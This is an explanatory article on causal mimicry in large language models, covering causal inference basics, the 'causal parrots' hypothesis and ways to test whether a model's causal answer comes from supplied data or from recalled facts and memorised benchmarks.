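# Causal mimicry in large language models: testing whether a causal answer comes from the data or from the variable names

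## What causal mimicry is and how causal questions are answered from data

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions about cause and effect in fluent prose. Causal mimicry is answering such a question by repeating a causal claim learned in training when the answer should come from supplied data. The topic lies between causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the consequences of actions, and the testing of language models. It matters in practice because people now give models their own tables, usually hoping to find something nobody has written down yet.

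A model is given a table with one row per person, showing age, whether the person smoked, and whether the person died within twenty years. It is then asked whether smoking raised mortality among these people. The model can reach "yes" by three routes. It can ignore the table and recall the claim, which appears many times in its training text. It can read off the raw association by comparing the share of smokers who died with the share of non-smokers who died. Or it can adjust for confounders, here by comparing smokers with non-smokers of the same age and then averaging over the ages. Only recall is causal mimicry. Reading off the raw association uses the data but makes the older mistake of treating association as causation, which statistics courses warn about.

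### From a table to a causal effect

Most such tables hold observational data, which record what happened without anyone assigning the treatment (the field's word for any supposed cause, medical or not). In an experiment, a researcher decides who gets the treatment, ideally at random. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, uses the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Motivation is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts their association.

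Some invented figures show how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them motivated, with these numbers finding work:

| | Enrolled | Did not enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 300 of 400 (75%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Not motivated | 35 of 100 (35%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Everyone | 335 of 500 (67%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

The raw association is 29 percentage points. Yet among the motivated the gap is 5 points, and among the unmotivated it is also 5. The other 24 points arise because four fifths of the enrolled were motivated, against one fifth of the rest. Adjustment removes them by giving both groups the same mix of people. With A for the treatment (1 or 0), Y for the outcome and L for the confounder, Wang and colleagues' formula is

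$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_L\{\mathbb{E}(Y \mid A=1, L) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid A=0, L)\}$$

where ATE is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome if everyone were treated compared with if no one were. The outer average runs over L as it occurs in the whole population. The raw association, on the other hand, averages the enrolled over their own mix of L and the others over theirs.

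The formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, chiefly that L covers all the confounding and that every kind of person had some chance of enrolling and some chance of not enrolling. If these assumptions hold, the effect is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data, combined with the assumptions, would determine it. If nobody had recorded motivation, a bigger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading 29 points.

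A causal graph is a way of drawing these assumptions. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops; for job training the arrows run from motivation to enrolment, from motivation to work, and from enrolment to work. A structural causal model adds to the graph a rule and random noise that produce each variable from its direct causes:

$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A = f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

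Here the ε terms stand for everything outside the model, such as luck or a cousin who is hiring. The do-operator, written do(A = 1), means that someone sets A to 1 from outside. We compute the result by replacing the rule for A with the constant 1 and leaving the other rules alone. In the graph, this erases every arrow into A, which is why experiments are so informative. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* that an intervention cuts the link to a common cause, so any correlation that remains must come from a real effect. If officials had assigned training places by lottery and the trainees still did better, motivation could not be the reason.

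Causal discovery is the reverse task of working out a causal graph, or the direction of one arrow, from data or other information. For example, an analyst might conclude from weather-station records that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. Observational data are often not enough to determine the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C. In both, A and C become independent once B is fixed, so no test of independence can distinguish them, and the analyst needs further assumptions about the form of the relationships.

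### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the information they need. The lowest is association (what does a symptom tell us about a disease?), written P(y | x). Next is intervention (what if we ban cigarettes?), written P(y | do(x)). The highest is the counterfactual, which asks how a past event would have gone under different conditions (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?). It is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

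All three levels apply to the smoking table. The associational question is whether the smokers in it died more often. The interventional question is whether fewer people would have died if nobody had smoked, and a counterfactual question is whether one particular smoker who died would be alive had she never started. Answers at a higher level also settle the questions at the levels below it. But Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. "Does smoking raise mortality?" is a question about intervention, so an observational table alone is not enough to answer it.

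Adjustment needs a causal assumption that is not in the table, which makes it hard to separate data from prior knowledge cleanly. Pearl works through a graph in which one variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, as motivation does above, and finds that it has no testable implications, so no data could refute it. Nothing in the job-training counts shows that motivation came before enrolment. If the programme itself produced the motivation, adjusting for it would wrongly remove part of the programme's effect. A human analyst uses the meaning of the column names to decide what to adjust for, and a model that does the same is engaging in mimicry only if it also takes its conclusion from the names.

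### How the table reaches the model

The simplest way to give a model data is to put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives, either as rows or as summary figures such as the percentage of smokers who died in each age group. CLadder, a set of test questions by Jin and colleagues, includes questions that supply probabilities. To answer these, according to Kasetty and colleagues, a model must extract the causal graph from the wording, find the formula that fits the graph, and apply it to the numbers. Cai and colleagues supplied a whole table with its variable names and asked for the causal relationships. Kasetty and colleagues criticize both designs for mixing causal reasoning with statistical calculation, so that an arithmetic error can look like a failure to understand causes. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) cites evidence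 that performance depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and that supplying observational data does not guarantee more reliable answers.

The other way is to give the model a file and let it write and run code. It can then fit a regression to far more rows than a prompt would hold, and the code does the arithmetic. The model still chooses which columns to adjust for and writes the conclusion. Memorised knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without any data in the prompt, can influence either step.

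### The causal parrots hypothesis

The more common label for a model that answers from recall is "causal parrot". Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Causal Parrots* from "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Bender and colleagues had applied to language models in 2021. It has since appeared in the trade press, where AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents* uses it for scoring well by recalling a familiar example instead of reasoning through the structure. The rarer label "causal mimicry" has the advantage of describing an act rather than a kind of machine, since the same model may repeat a claim on one question and calculate on the next.

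Zečević and colleagues ask why language models often get causal questions right, even though they are trained only by passively taking in text and, by the theorem about levels, passive observation cannot yield answers about interventions. Their proposed explanation is that text is an unusual kind of observation because it already contains causal facts. One can learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places and running a discovery algorithm on the pairs, or by reading it on Wikipedia. A model that learns by reading gets the finding without the measurements, and it picks up false claims in the same way.

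To make this precise, they define a "meta" structural causal model. An ordinary model has variables such as chocolate consumption, while the variables in a meta-model take facts about another causal model as their values, so observing the meta-model is enough to answer questions about interventions in that other model. Their example is the correlation across countries between chocolate eaten per head and Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.791), which they attribute to national wealth. In a toy version, three fair coins represent wealth, taste for chocolate and scientific luck. Chocolate consumption is high when the wealth and taste coins both land heads, and the number of laureates is high when the wealth and luck coins both do.

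A quarter of countries then have many laureates. Among countries with high chocolate consumption the share is a half, because their wealth coin must have landed heads. If every country is forced to eat chocolate, the share is a quarter again. The meta-model for this world has a single variable, W, whose value is the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who knows W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, conclude that forcing people to eat chocolate doesn't change the share, and answer "a quarter" without performing any intervention.

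Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer exactly when doing so minimises its training error. On this view, whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best prediction of what follows the question.

They show much less than they argue, as they partly acknowledge. A proof would have to identify the meta-model behind the training text, show that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and show that models do give those facts as answers. They judge the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and test only the third. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. When the models were asked to rebuild known causal graphs from variable names, their answers were noisy.

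In a further experiment, closer to the proposed mechanism, Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, and wrote each pair as sentences in both the correct and the reversed direction. They converted the sentences into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar sentences near each other) and answered each new causal question by copying the label of the nearest stored sentence. The database held a word-for-word match for smoking and cancer, and the method found the causal arrow under all five wordings of the question. It beat direct questioning of GPT-3 on three of six data sets, but it was poor at identifying the direction of causation. For one wording of a question about driving and fuel, in the nearest sentence, lack of fuel caused driving. The experimenters supplied both the facts and the matching rule, so the result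 shows that matching sentences can answer some causal questions, but not that language models answer them this way.

The conjecture is also hard to refute, because a correct answer can be put down to a fact in the training text, and a wrong one to a fact that was missing or that the model failed to memorise. Zečević and colleagues explain wrong answers this way when they call the models "underwhelming" parrots. But one of their own results is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. They told the models about causal chains among made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg and asked what followed. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six, although the training text cannot have contained the effects of these invented things. A defender could rightly reply that the text does contain the rule for chaining causes, but applying a known rule to an unknown case is much of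 what people mean by reasoning.

Later evidence also counts against the strong form of the claim. Kasetty and colleagues described causal graphs to models in words, then described an intervention and asked which relationships it had changed. The GPT models did about as well when the intervention broke a familiar relationship as when the variables were random letters, which pure recall would not produce. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no benefit from having the causal sentences in the training data. This is limited evidence, because one of its two tasks was to classify the kind of causal claim a sentence makes, which a careful reader can do without having seen the sentence before.

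Zečević and colleagues' broadest claim is that language models "cannot be causal", because they learn from text alone, with no explicit causal assumptions built in. This has little bearing on what a trained model can do with a table it is given. Their remark that current models cannot process physical measurements is also out of date, since models now run code. Their account of recall still holds, and a test for mimicry has to detect when an answer comes from recall.

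### Why a right answer does not reveal its route

In the smoking example, recall leads to "yes", and in most real tables so do the raw association and adjustment. A "yes" therefore does not show which of the three the model used. Higher accuracy on causal questions does not settle this by itself, because *Caliper* (2026) notes that it can reflect causal inference or merely richer associations with names such as smoking and cancer. A more capable model will probably have more of both. The model's explanation is not decisive either, since sentences about the need to adjust for age are as common in training text as the claim about smoking.

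A numerical answer gives more evidence of how a model reached it than a "yes" does. If a model is asked how much the training programme above raised employment, an answer of 29 points almost certainly means it reported the raw association, and an answer of 5 means it adjusted. The model is unlikely to have recalled either figure, because the table is invented. The inference is weaker with a published data set. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a model reconstructed several well-known causal graphs almost perfectly without being given any context about them, so an exact answer on those graphs may come from memory.

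The neurobiologist Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for the habit of conceding that a machine, an animal or a member of a disfavoured group has performed well, then denying that the performance is evidence of intelligence. A correct answer about smoking does not prove either parroting or analysis. Distinguishing them requires a table for which recall, the raw association and adjustment give different answers.

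## Choosing a dataset that settles the causal question

A test for causal mimicry compares a language model's answer with the answer the data support, so it needs a dataset that supports one, and many do not. The data support an answer when the causal quantity is identifiable, meaning that any two structural causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same distribution of data also give the same value for that quantity. If two such models give different values, anyone who answers must use knowledge from elsewhere. A language model that relies on the variable names in that situation is doing what a competent analyst would do, and a good test would not penalize it.

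### Two correlated variables

Suppose someone records whether it rains and whether a pavement is wet on each of 100 days. It rains on 30 days, and the pavement is wet on 27 of them. It is also wet on 7 of the 70 days without rain, perhaps because of a sprinkler. The graph rain → wet reproduces these counts with three numbers: rain on 30% of days, a wet pavement on 90% of rainy days, and a wet pavement on 10% of the others. The graph wet → rain also reproduces them with three numbers: a wet pavement on 34% of days, rain on 79% of those days (27 of 34), and rain on 5% of the days when the pavement is dry (3 of 66). Both graphs fit the data perfectly, and people reject the second because they know what the words mean.

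Graphs that can produce exactly the same distributions are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. With only two variables, there is no third where arrows could meet, so the graphs with the arrow in either direction are equivalent. An unrecorded common cause of both variables would also fit the data.

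Recording a third variable sometimes helps determine the direction of causation. If the data also include whether the sprinkler ran, and it runs regardless of the weather, then sprinkler and rain are unrelated over all days. They are related among days with a wet pavement, because a wet pavement without rain suggests that the sprinkler ran. No chain or fork through the pavement produces that pattern. If no unrecorded variable influences two of the three, and the independence is not a numerical coincidence, the data establish that rain and the sprinkler each cause the pavement to be wet.

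In a larger graph, the data therefore usually determine some arrows and leave others open. The standard summary, described in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), draws an arrow only where all equivalent graphs agree on the direction, and a plain line where they differ. A fair test would score the arrows and ignore the direction of the plain lines. Cai, Liu and Song (2024) note in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that observational data determine a graph only up to equivalence, but they score models on nine real datasets by the share of all the arrows in an expert graph that each model finds. On arrows that the data leave open, a high score may mean only that the model knows some biology or engineering.

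### The linear non-Gaussian exception

Two variables can be enough if the analyst assumes more about how they are related. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) introduced LiNGAM, which recovers the whole graph from observational data when four conditions hold: the graph has no loops, each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, there are no unrecorded confounders, and the noise terms are independent and do not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

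LiNGAM infers causal direction from the errors left after fitting a straight line. It assumes continuous variables, but an example with two coin tosses is simpler. Let x and the noise e each be +1 or −1, decided by separate fair coin tosses, and let y = x + e, so that x causes y. The best line for predicting y from x is y = x. Its error is e, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance whatever x is. In the wrong direction, the best line for predicting x from y is x = y/2, with error (x − e)/2. That error is 0 when y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when y is 0. The size of the error depends on y, which shows that this direction is wrong.

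The same happens in general because the wrong-way error and its predictor each contain both sources of randomness. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) cites the theorem behind this (Darmois–Skitovich), under which two such sums cannot be independent if they share a non-Gaussian component. With Gaussian noise, the error is independent of the predictor in both directions, so this test cannot tell which direction is causal.

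The check has to test for any dependence between the residual and the predictor, not just correlation. In the coin example, the wrong-way error averages zero at every value of y, so it is uncorrelated with y. Least squares guarantees this lack of correlation in either direction. Cai and colleagues describe the step as checking whether the residual correlates with the predictor, but taken literally, that check could never find a direction. Their test case is still a good idea. They take a well-known dataset on family heights and simulate the father's height as a linear function of the child's height plus skewed noise, so the data determine a causal direction that nobody would guess from the names.

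Shimizu and colleagues warn that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions. Someone who simulates the data knows that they hold, but the model can't fully confirm this from the data, so the prompt should state them. It should also supply plenty of rows and a way to run calculations, since hardly anyone could tell whether residuals are independent by reading a column of numbers.

### The Whickham smoking survey

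A question about the size of an effect, with the confounder named and recorded, avoids most of these difficulties. The best-known real example concerns smoking. In 1972–74 a survey recorded the smoking habits of women in Whickham, near Newcastle in the north of England, and a follow-up twenty years later recorded who had died. Appleton, French and Vanderpump published the comparison in 1996. It covers 1,314 women who either smoked at the time of the first survey or had never smoked. According to R Documentation's *wwomen*, the manual page for one copy of the data, it leaves out 162 women who had given up and 18 whose habits nobody had recorded. Kenah (2024), in *Rothman diagrams*, gives the counts in two age groups:

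| Age at first survey | Smokers who died | Non-smokers who died |
|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | 97 of 533 (18.2%) | 65 of 539 (12.1%) |
| 65 and over | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 165 of 193 (85.5%) |
| All | 139 of 582 (23.9%) | 230 of 732 (31.4%) |

Overall, smokers died less often than non-smokers, by 7.5 percentage points, but within each age group they died at least as often. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole table reverses within its subgroups. It arises because half of the younger women smoked but only a fifth of the older ones did, and most of the older women died within twenty years whether they smoked or not.

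Adjustment gives smokers and non-smokers the age mix of the whole sample, which was 81.6% under 65 and 18.4% older:

$$\text{smokers: } 0.816 \times 18.2\% + 0.184 \times 85.7\% \approx 30.6\%$$

$$\text{non-smokers: } 0.816 \times 12.1\% + 0.184 \times 85.5\% \approx 25.6\%$$

The adjusted difference is +5 points, so after allowing for age, smokers died more often. Kenah also calculates that, with these same four death rates, the raw difference could lie anywhere from −67 to +74 points, depending on the ages of the smokers and non-smokers. Someone given the table without its age column would be right to distrust it and rely on what they already knew about smoking.

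The evidence in this case is less clear than its reputation suggests. *Whickham data*, an online analysis that splits the women under 65 into two age groups, gets the same totals and estimates that smokers' age-adjusted odds of death were 1.25 times those of non-smokers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.73, so the data from these women alone are compatible with smoking having no effect. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) uses finer age groups and finds one in which smokers died less often. Kenah adds that some confounding probably remains within the broad groups.

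The survey has a more basic defect as a test for mimicry, because a model that recites "smoking raised mortality" gives the same answer as one that analyses the data correctly. Only a model that reads off the raw association gives a different answer, so the dataset can reveal a failure to adjust for age but can't show whether the model is reciting. The model may also have memorised the example. Copies of the data come with add-on packages for R, a free statistics language, and R Documentation's *Whickham* cites the 1996 article by its full title, which describes the data as an example of Simpson's paradox. A model could reproduce the entire argument about age, including the correct figures, without using the table in front of it.

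### An invented table on which recall fails

The remedy is a table with the same column names but different numbers. Suppose 1,000 people, with age as the only confounder:

| | Smokers who died | Non-smokers who died | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (600 people) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | −5 points |
| Older (400 people) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | −10 points |
| Everyone | 60 of 500 (12%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | −22 points |

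The raw association is 12% minus 34%, or −22 points. For the adjusted figure, both groups get the age mix of the whole population, 60% younger and 40% older:

$$\text{smokers: } 0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 3\% + 16\% = 19\%$$

$$\text{non-smokers: } 0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 6\% + 20\% = 26\%$$

The average treatment effect in this invented population is therefore 19% minus 26%, or −7 points. Smoking lowers mortality here, which makes the table useful because it contradicts medical fact. A model that answers from memory will report that smoking raises mortality, one that reads off the raw association will report −22, and one that adjusts will report −7. The table also exposes a subtler use of memory, in which a model has learned the Whickham lesson as a formula ("smokers seem to do better, but adjust for age and the harm appears"). Such a model will report a reversal, but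 adjustment only shrinks the difference by two thirds, without changing its sign.

Two other answers deserve credit because they also use the data to adjust for age, each for a different population. Weighting the age groups by their shares among smokers (80% younger) gives −6, the effect on those who smoked. Weighting them by their shares among non-smokers gives −8. The question should therefore specify the population.

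If the test accepts only a verbal answer, the table needs a small change, because "lowers" fits both −22 and −7. If 40 of the 400 younger smokers and 50 of the 100 older smokers die, smokers and non-smokers die at equal rates within each age group, but the raw difference is still negative, at −16 points. Answering from the variable names then gives "raises", comparing the raw rates gives "lowers", and adjusting for age gives "makes no difference".

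A larger sample also leaves less room for reasonable doubt. With 1,000 people, the 95% interval around −7 runs from about −12 to −2, which a cautious reader might consider weak evidence for such an odd conclusion. Multiplying every count by ten narrows the interval to between about −9 and −5.

### Stating the assumptions and the question

As with motivation in the job-training example, the counts alone do not show that age is a confounder, so the prompt must include this fact. If the extra column had recorded a result of smoking, such as blood pressure in later life, and nothing had confounded the comparison, the right answer from the same numbers would have been −22.

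How much the question should tell the model depends on what the test is for. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five versions of each question, from one that names the confounder and asks for adjustment to one with no hints. The version without hints also tests whether the model adjusts without being told to. The explicit version is better for testing mimicry alone, because it rules out another explanation for a wrong number, which is that the model wasn't told to adjust.

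The wording must also make clear whether the question is about the dataset or the world. "Does smoking raise mortality?" is about the world, and the right answer is still yes whatever the invented table shows, because a thousand rows of unknown origin should not outweigh decades of research. Counting this "yes" as mimicry would be a mistake. A better question would be "In the population this table describes, with age as the only confounder, by how many percentage points did smoking change the risk of death?" A model that answers −7 passes, even if it adds that the figures look wrong.

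### Simulated data, column order and repeated runs

Simulation guarantees that a right answer exists and that nobody has published it. For the smoking example, a short program assigns each person to the younger group with probability 0.6, makes them a smoker with probability 2/3 if younger and 1/4 if older, and then draws whether they die, with probability 5%, 10%, 40% or 50% according to the table. These probabilities fix the true effect at −7 points, though the counts vary slightly between runs. Du and colleagues take the same approach with 75 datasets, whose true effects follow from the structural causal models that generated them.

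The order of the columns can reveal the causal answer. A table headed "age, smoked, died" is already in causal order, so a model that assumes each column affects the next gets most of the graph right without using the names or the numbers. Cai and colleagues noticed this behavior in the models they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, but they give no figure for how often it occurred.

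A training experiment on a model from the same period isolates the effect of the order in which events are mentioned. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, further training on 36,000 short passages about invented events with names like "event12". In one version, every sentence mentioned the earlier event first, as in "event12 preceded event30". The model then chose between three options: the earlier event causes the later one, the later causes the earlier, or neither causes the other. It chose the first option 92.59% of the time when the wording kept the trained order ("event12 causes event30"), but 1.85% of the time when the wording reversed that order ("event30 is caused by event12"). Replacing the causal verbs with phrases such as "is related to" gave almost the same pattern, so the model had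 learned only which name comes first, not which event causes the other.

Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better, but reversing the order in a tenth of the training sentences weakened the habit. When the order was fully mixed, the models instead took "happened before" to mean "caused", and the larger ones did so more often. Joshi and colleagues suspect that models pick up the order habit from ordinary text. For 40 familiar causal relations in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, the cause came first in 60.77% of the places where cause and effect appeared close together, which is a modest lean. The experiment used an old model and sentences it was trained on, not a table in a prompt, so it doesn't show that current models read tables from left to right. But shuffling the columns takes little effort, and a three-column table has only six orders, so a tester can try them all.

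Cai and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset 15 times, and their results varied enough to justify repeated runs. On a dataset of share prices, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.33 even at the model's least random setting, so a single run would have told them very little. Simulating a new table for each run is better than shuffling one table, because every shuffle keeps the same chance patterns. The number of runs can be small if the answers agree, since a model choosing at random between "raises" and "lowers" has only a 1 in 32 chance of saying "lowers" five times in a row.

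## Asking for the answer without the data

The simplest test for causal mimicry is to remove the data and ask the question again in a new conversation, keeping the variable names, stated assumptions and wording the same. The model's answer is the names-only baseline. For the invented smoking table, the prompt could read: "A dataset records age, smoking and death within twenty years, and age is the only confounder. By how many percentage points did smoking change the risk of death in this population? You cannot see the records, so give your best guess." The prompt asks for a guess because the model might otherwise decline to answer, and counting refusals as errors would make the data look more useful than they were.

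The tester then marks both sets of answers with the same key. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 questions right with the tables and 17 right without them. The score of 18 is no longer evidence that the model can analyse data, since it does nearly as well without any. But the result doesn't prove that the model ignored the tables, because the questions may be like the Whickham survey, where a guess and a proper analysis agree. Comparing the answers one by one also helps, because the two totals can be similar even if adding the tables corrected some answers and made others wrong.

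A fall in accuracy shows that supplying the data made a difference, though not always a large or a helpful one. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) compared the two conditions on Asia, a small textbook network of eight variables and eight arrows about the causes of breathlessness. It scored the graphs by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) with coverage (the share of true arrows that the model proposed):

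$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 0.35 with names alone to 0.60 with names and data. But the number of corrections needed to turn its graph into the true one barely fell, from 22.0 to 21.8, and a graph with no arrows would have needed only eight. On another network, Survey, adding the data slightly lowered GPT-4's F1, from 0.45 to 0.41.

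The baseline also depends on the prompt. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* reports an F1 of 0.93 on the same Asia network for another method that uses only names. A low names-only score may therefore reflect only a poor prompt, so it is worth trying several wordings and using the highest score as the baseline.

### The Tübingen pairs

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, published in 2023 by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, drew wide attention to names-only answers. They used the Tübingen pairs, real cause-and-effect pairs such as altitude and temperature, which researchers had collected to test whether algorithms could find the direction of causation from measurements. Kıcıman and colleagues gave the models only the names of the two variables. Guessing would score about 50%, but accuracy reached 96% with the best prompts. Kasetty and colleagues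 repeated the test and got 80% from GPT-3, 89% from GPT-3.5 and 96% from GPT-4.

These models are old and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but people still misread it. As with rain and the wet pavement, data on two variables usually don't determine which one is the cause, so answering from the names is sensible. GPT-4's score of 96% shows that it knew many causal directions, but not what it would have done with a table that contradicted one of them. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) includes the pairs in its survey of tasks for lower levels of causal reasoning, and finds that a significant proportion of those tasks test existing knowledge.

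Kıcıman and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the collection, by showing them part of a row and asking for the rest. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), a survey, reports that GPT-3.5 filled in 58% of the missing cells correctly and reproduced 19% of the rows without error, compared with 61% and 25% for GPT-4. The collection was therefore probably in the training text, but GPT-4 must have used something besides memorised rows to get 96% of the directions right.

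### Facts and answer keys

A model that answers correctly without the data is probably using ordinary causal knowledge. If it has read that altitude lowers temperature, it will also do well on next year's weather records. It may instead have memorised the benchmark's published answers. Either can produce mimicry when the question is about supplied data, but memorised answers help only on that benchmark, so testers have tried to detect them separately.

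*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential* adapted the missing-cells idea to causal graphs. In one task, the model gets the name of a dataset and some of its variables and has to list the others. In another, it gets the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and has to supply the remaining arrows. A third task gives it a piece of the graph and asks for the missing variables and arrows together. The hardest version of each task gives no part of the answer at all. These are the F1 scores for that version of the first two tasks, on six well-known graphs and on four from papers published after the models' training data ended:

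| Graph | Listing the variables, given only the dataset's name | Drawing the arrows, given the name and all the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Each of the four recent graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores for listing variables are better evidence of a memorised benchmark than the scores for drawing arrows. Alarm has 37 variables, and medical knowledge alone would not lead someone to exactly that list. The arrow scores are more ambiguous. When all the variables are supplied, the task is the names-only baseline with the dataset's name added, and a doctor who had never heard of the Cancer network might also do well.

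Because these tests are noisy, a low score, even zero, is weak evidence that a graph is new to the model. One of the recent graphs concerns Alzheimer's disease, and the names-based method that scored 0.93 on Asia scored 0.54 on it. A model that can get half of a graph from the names should get some of it when a different prompt supplies the same names, so perhaps it scored zero because the memorisation prompt led it to decline or to answer in unusable terms. Some scores also fell as the model received more of the answer. On Alarm, the score for arrows dropped from 0.49 with none of the answer supplied to zero with three quarters supplied.

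The drop from 0.93 to 0.54 does not measure memorisation alone either, because the five experts who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal. The graph keeps the arrows that at least two of them accepted, so some of the model's answers that were counted as errors may be defensible.

A small model from 2025 offers a cleaner separation of facts from answer keys. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, asked GPT-5-nano to write out five published networks from their names alone. They also gave it pairs of variables with short descriptions and asked, in separate prompts, whether a causal link existed and which way it ran:

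| Network | What it recited | Direction right | Existence right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | nearly everything | 100% | 68.4% |
| Sports | 2 of 15 arrows | 100% | 91.7% |
| Property | no correct arrows | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Alarm | an empty list | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| SimSUM | 20 variables, 5 of them correct | 100% | 76.0% |

When GPT-5-nano recited the Asia network, it left out one variable, "either", which is true when a patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. In the real network, those diseases are linked to the X-ray result and to breathlessness through "either", but GPT-5-nano drew arrows directly from the diseases to both. It could have drawn most of these arrows from medical knowledge, but that knowledge probably wouldn't have led it to include a visit to Asia as a variable, so Tench and Demeester are right to see a high degree of memorisation.

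On Sports and SimSUM, however, the model got every direction right without being able to recite the network. General knowledge of football and respiratory disease can explain that result, but a memorised network can't. Memorising Asia also didn't help the model much when it was asked about one pair of variables at a time, since it was right about whether a link existed only 68.4% of the time. The percentages may rest on few questions, because Tench and Demeester consulted the model only where statistical algorithms had left the answer unresolved.

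Averaged over the five networks, accuracy was 93.3% on direction and 66.4% on existence. Part of the gap comes from choices the networks' builders made. Alarm has no causal connection between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen), although a model might reasonably expect one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) found a similar weakness on several public networks, where a model working without data proposed nearly all the true arrows but also many false ones. A names-only baseline will therefore tend to be higher for questions about direction than for questions about whether two variables are causally linked.

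### When no trace of memorisation turns up

In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 had memorised their benchmarks and found no sign that it had. In their system, GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from variable names and descriptions, and statistical tests on the data then flag arrows for the model to reconsider. When they asked the model to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper, its endings were plausible but wrong. When they described the variables and asked which paper had used them, it either failed to name a paper or named the wrong one.

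KaPatel and colleagues then tested whether the model was relying on memory. The published graph for one benchmark, a simulated chemical plant, labels its variables X1, X2 and so on. They gave the model those labels without the descriptions, so that it could still reproduce the graph if it had memorised it. F1 fell from 0.209 to 0.07. The drop is evidence against memorisation, although the original score had shown little sign of it. On the other benchmarks they used neutral names and reworded the descriptions, and most scores held up. F1 on a set of weather-station measurements was 0.79, compared with 0.75 with the original wording.

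This is reasonable evidence that the model didn't memorize the benchmark's answers, but no evidence against recall of ordinary facts, because the reworded descriptions kept their meaning. A model that has learned how sunlight affects temperature can use that knowledge under any wording. The scores also come from the whole system, including the statistical tests, so they aren't a pure names-only baseline.

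Failing to find memorised test items proves little. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) notes this limit of its own detector, which asks a model to continue a test item and looks for a near-exact match. A match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, but nobody knows how many memorised items the detector misses.

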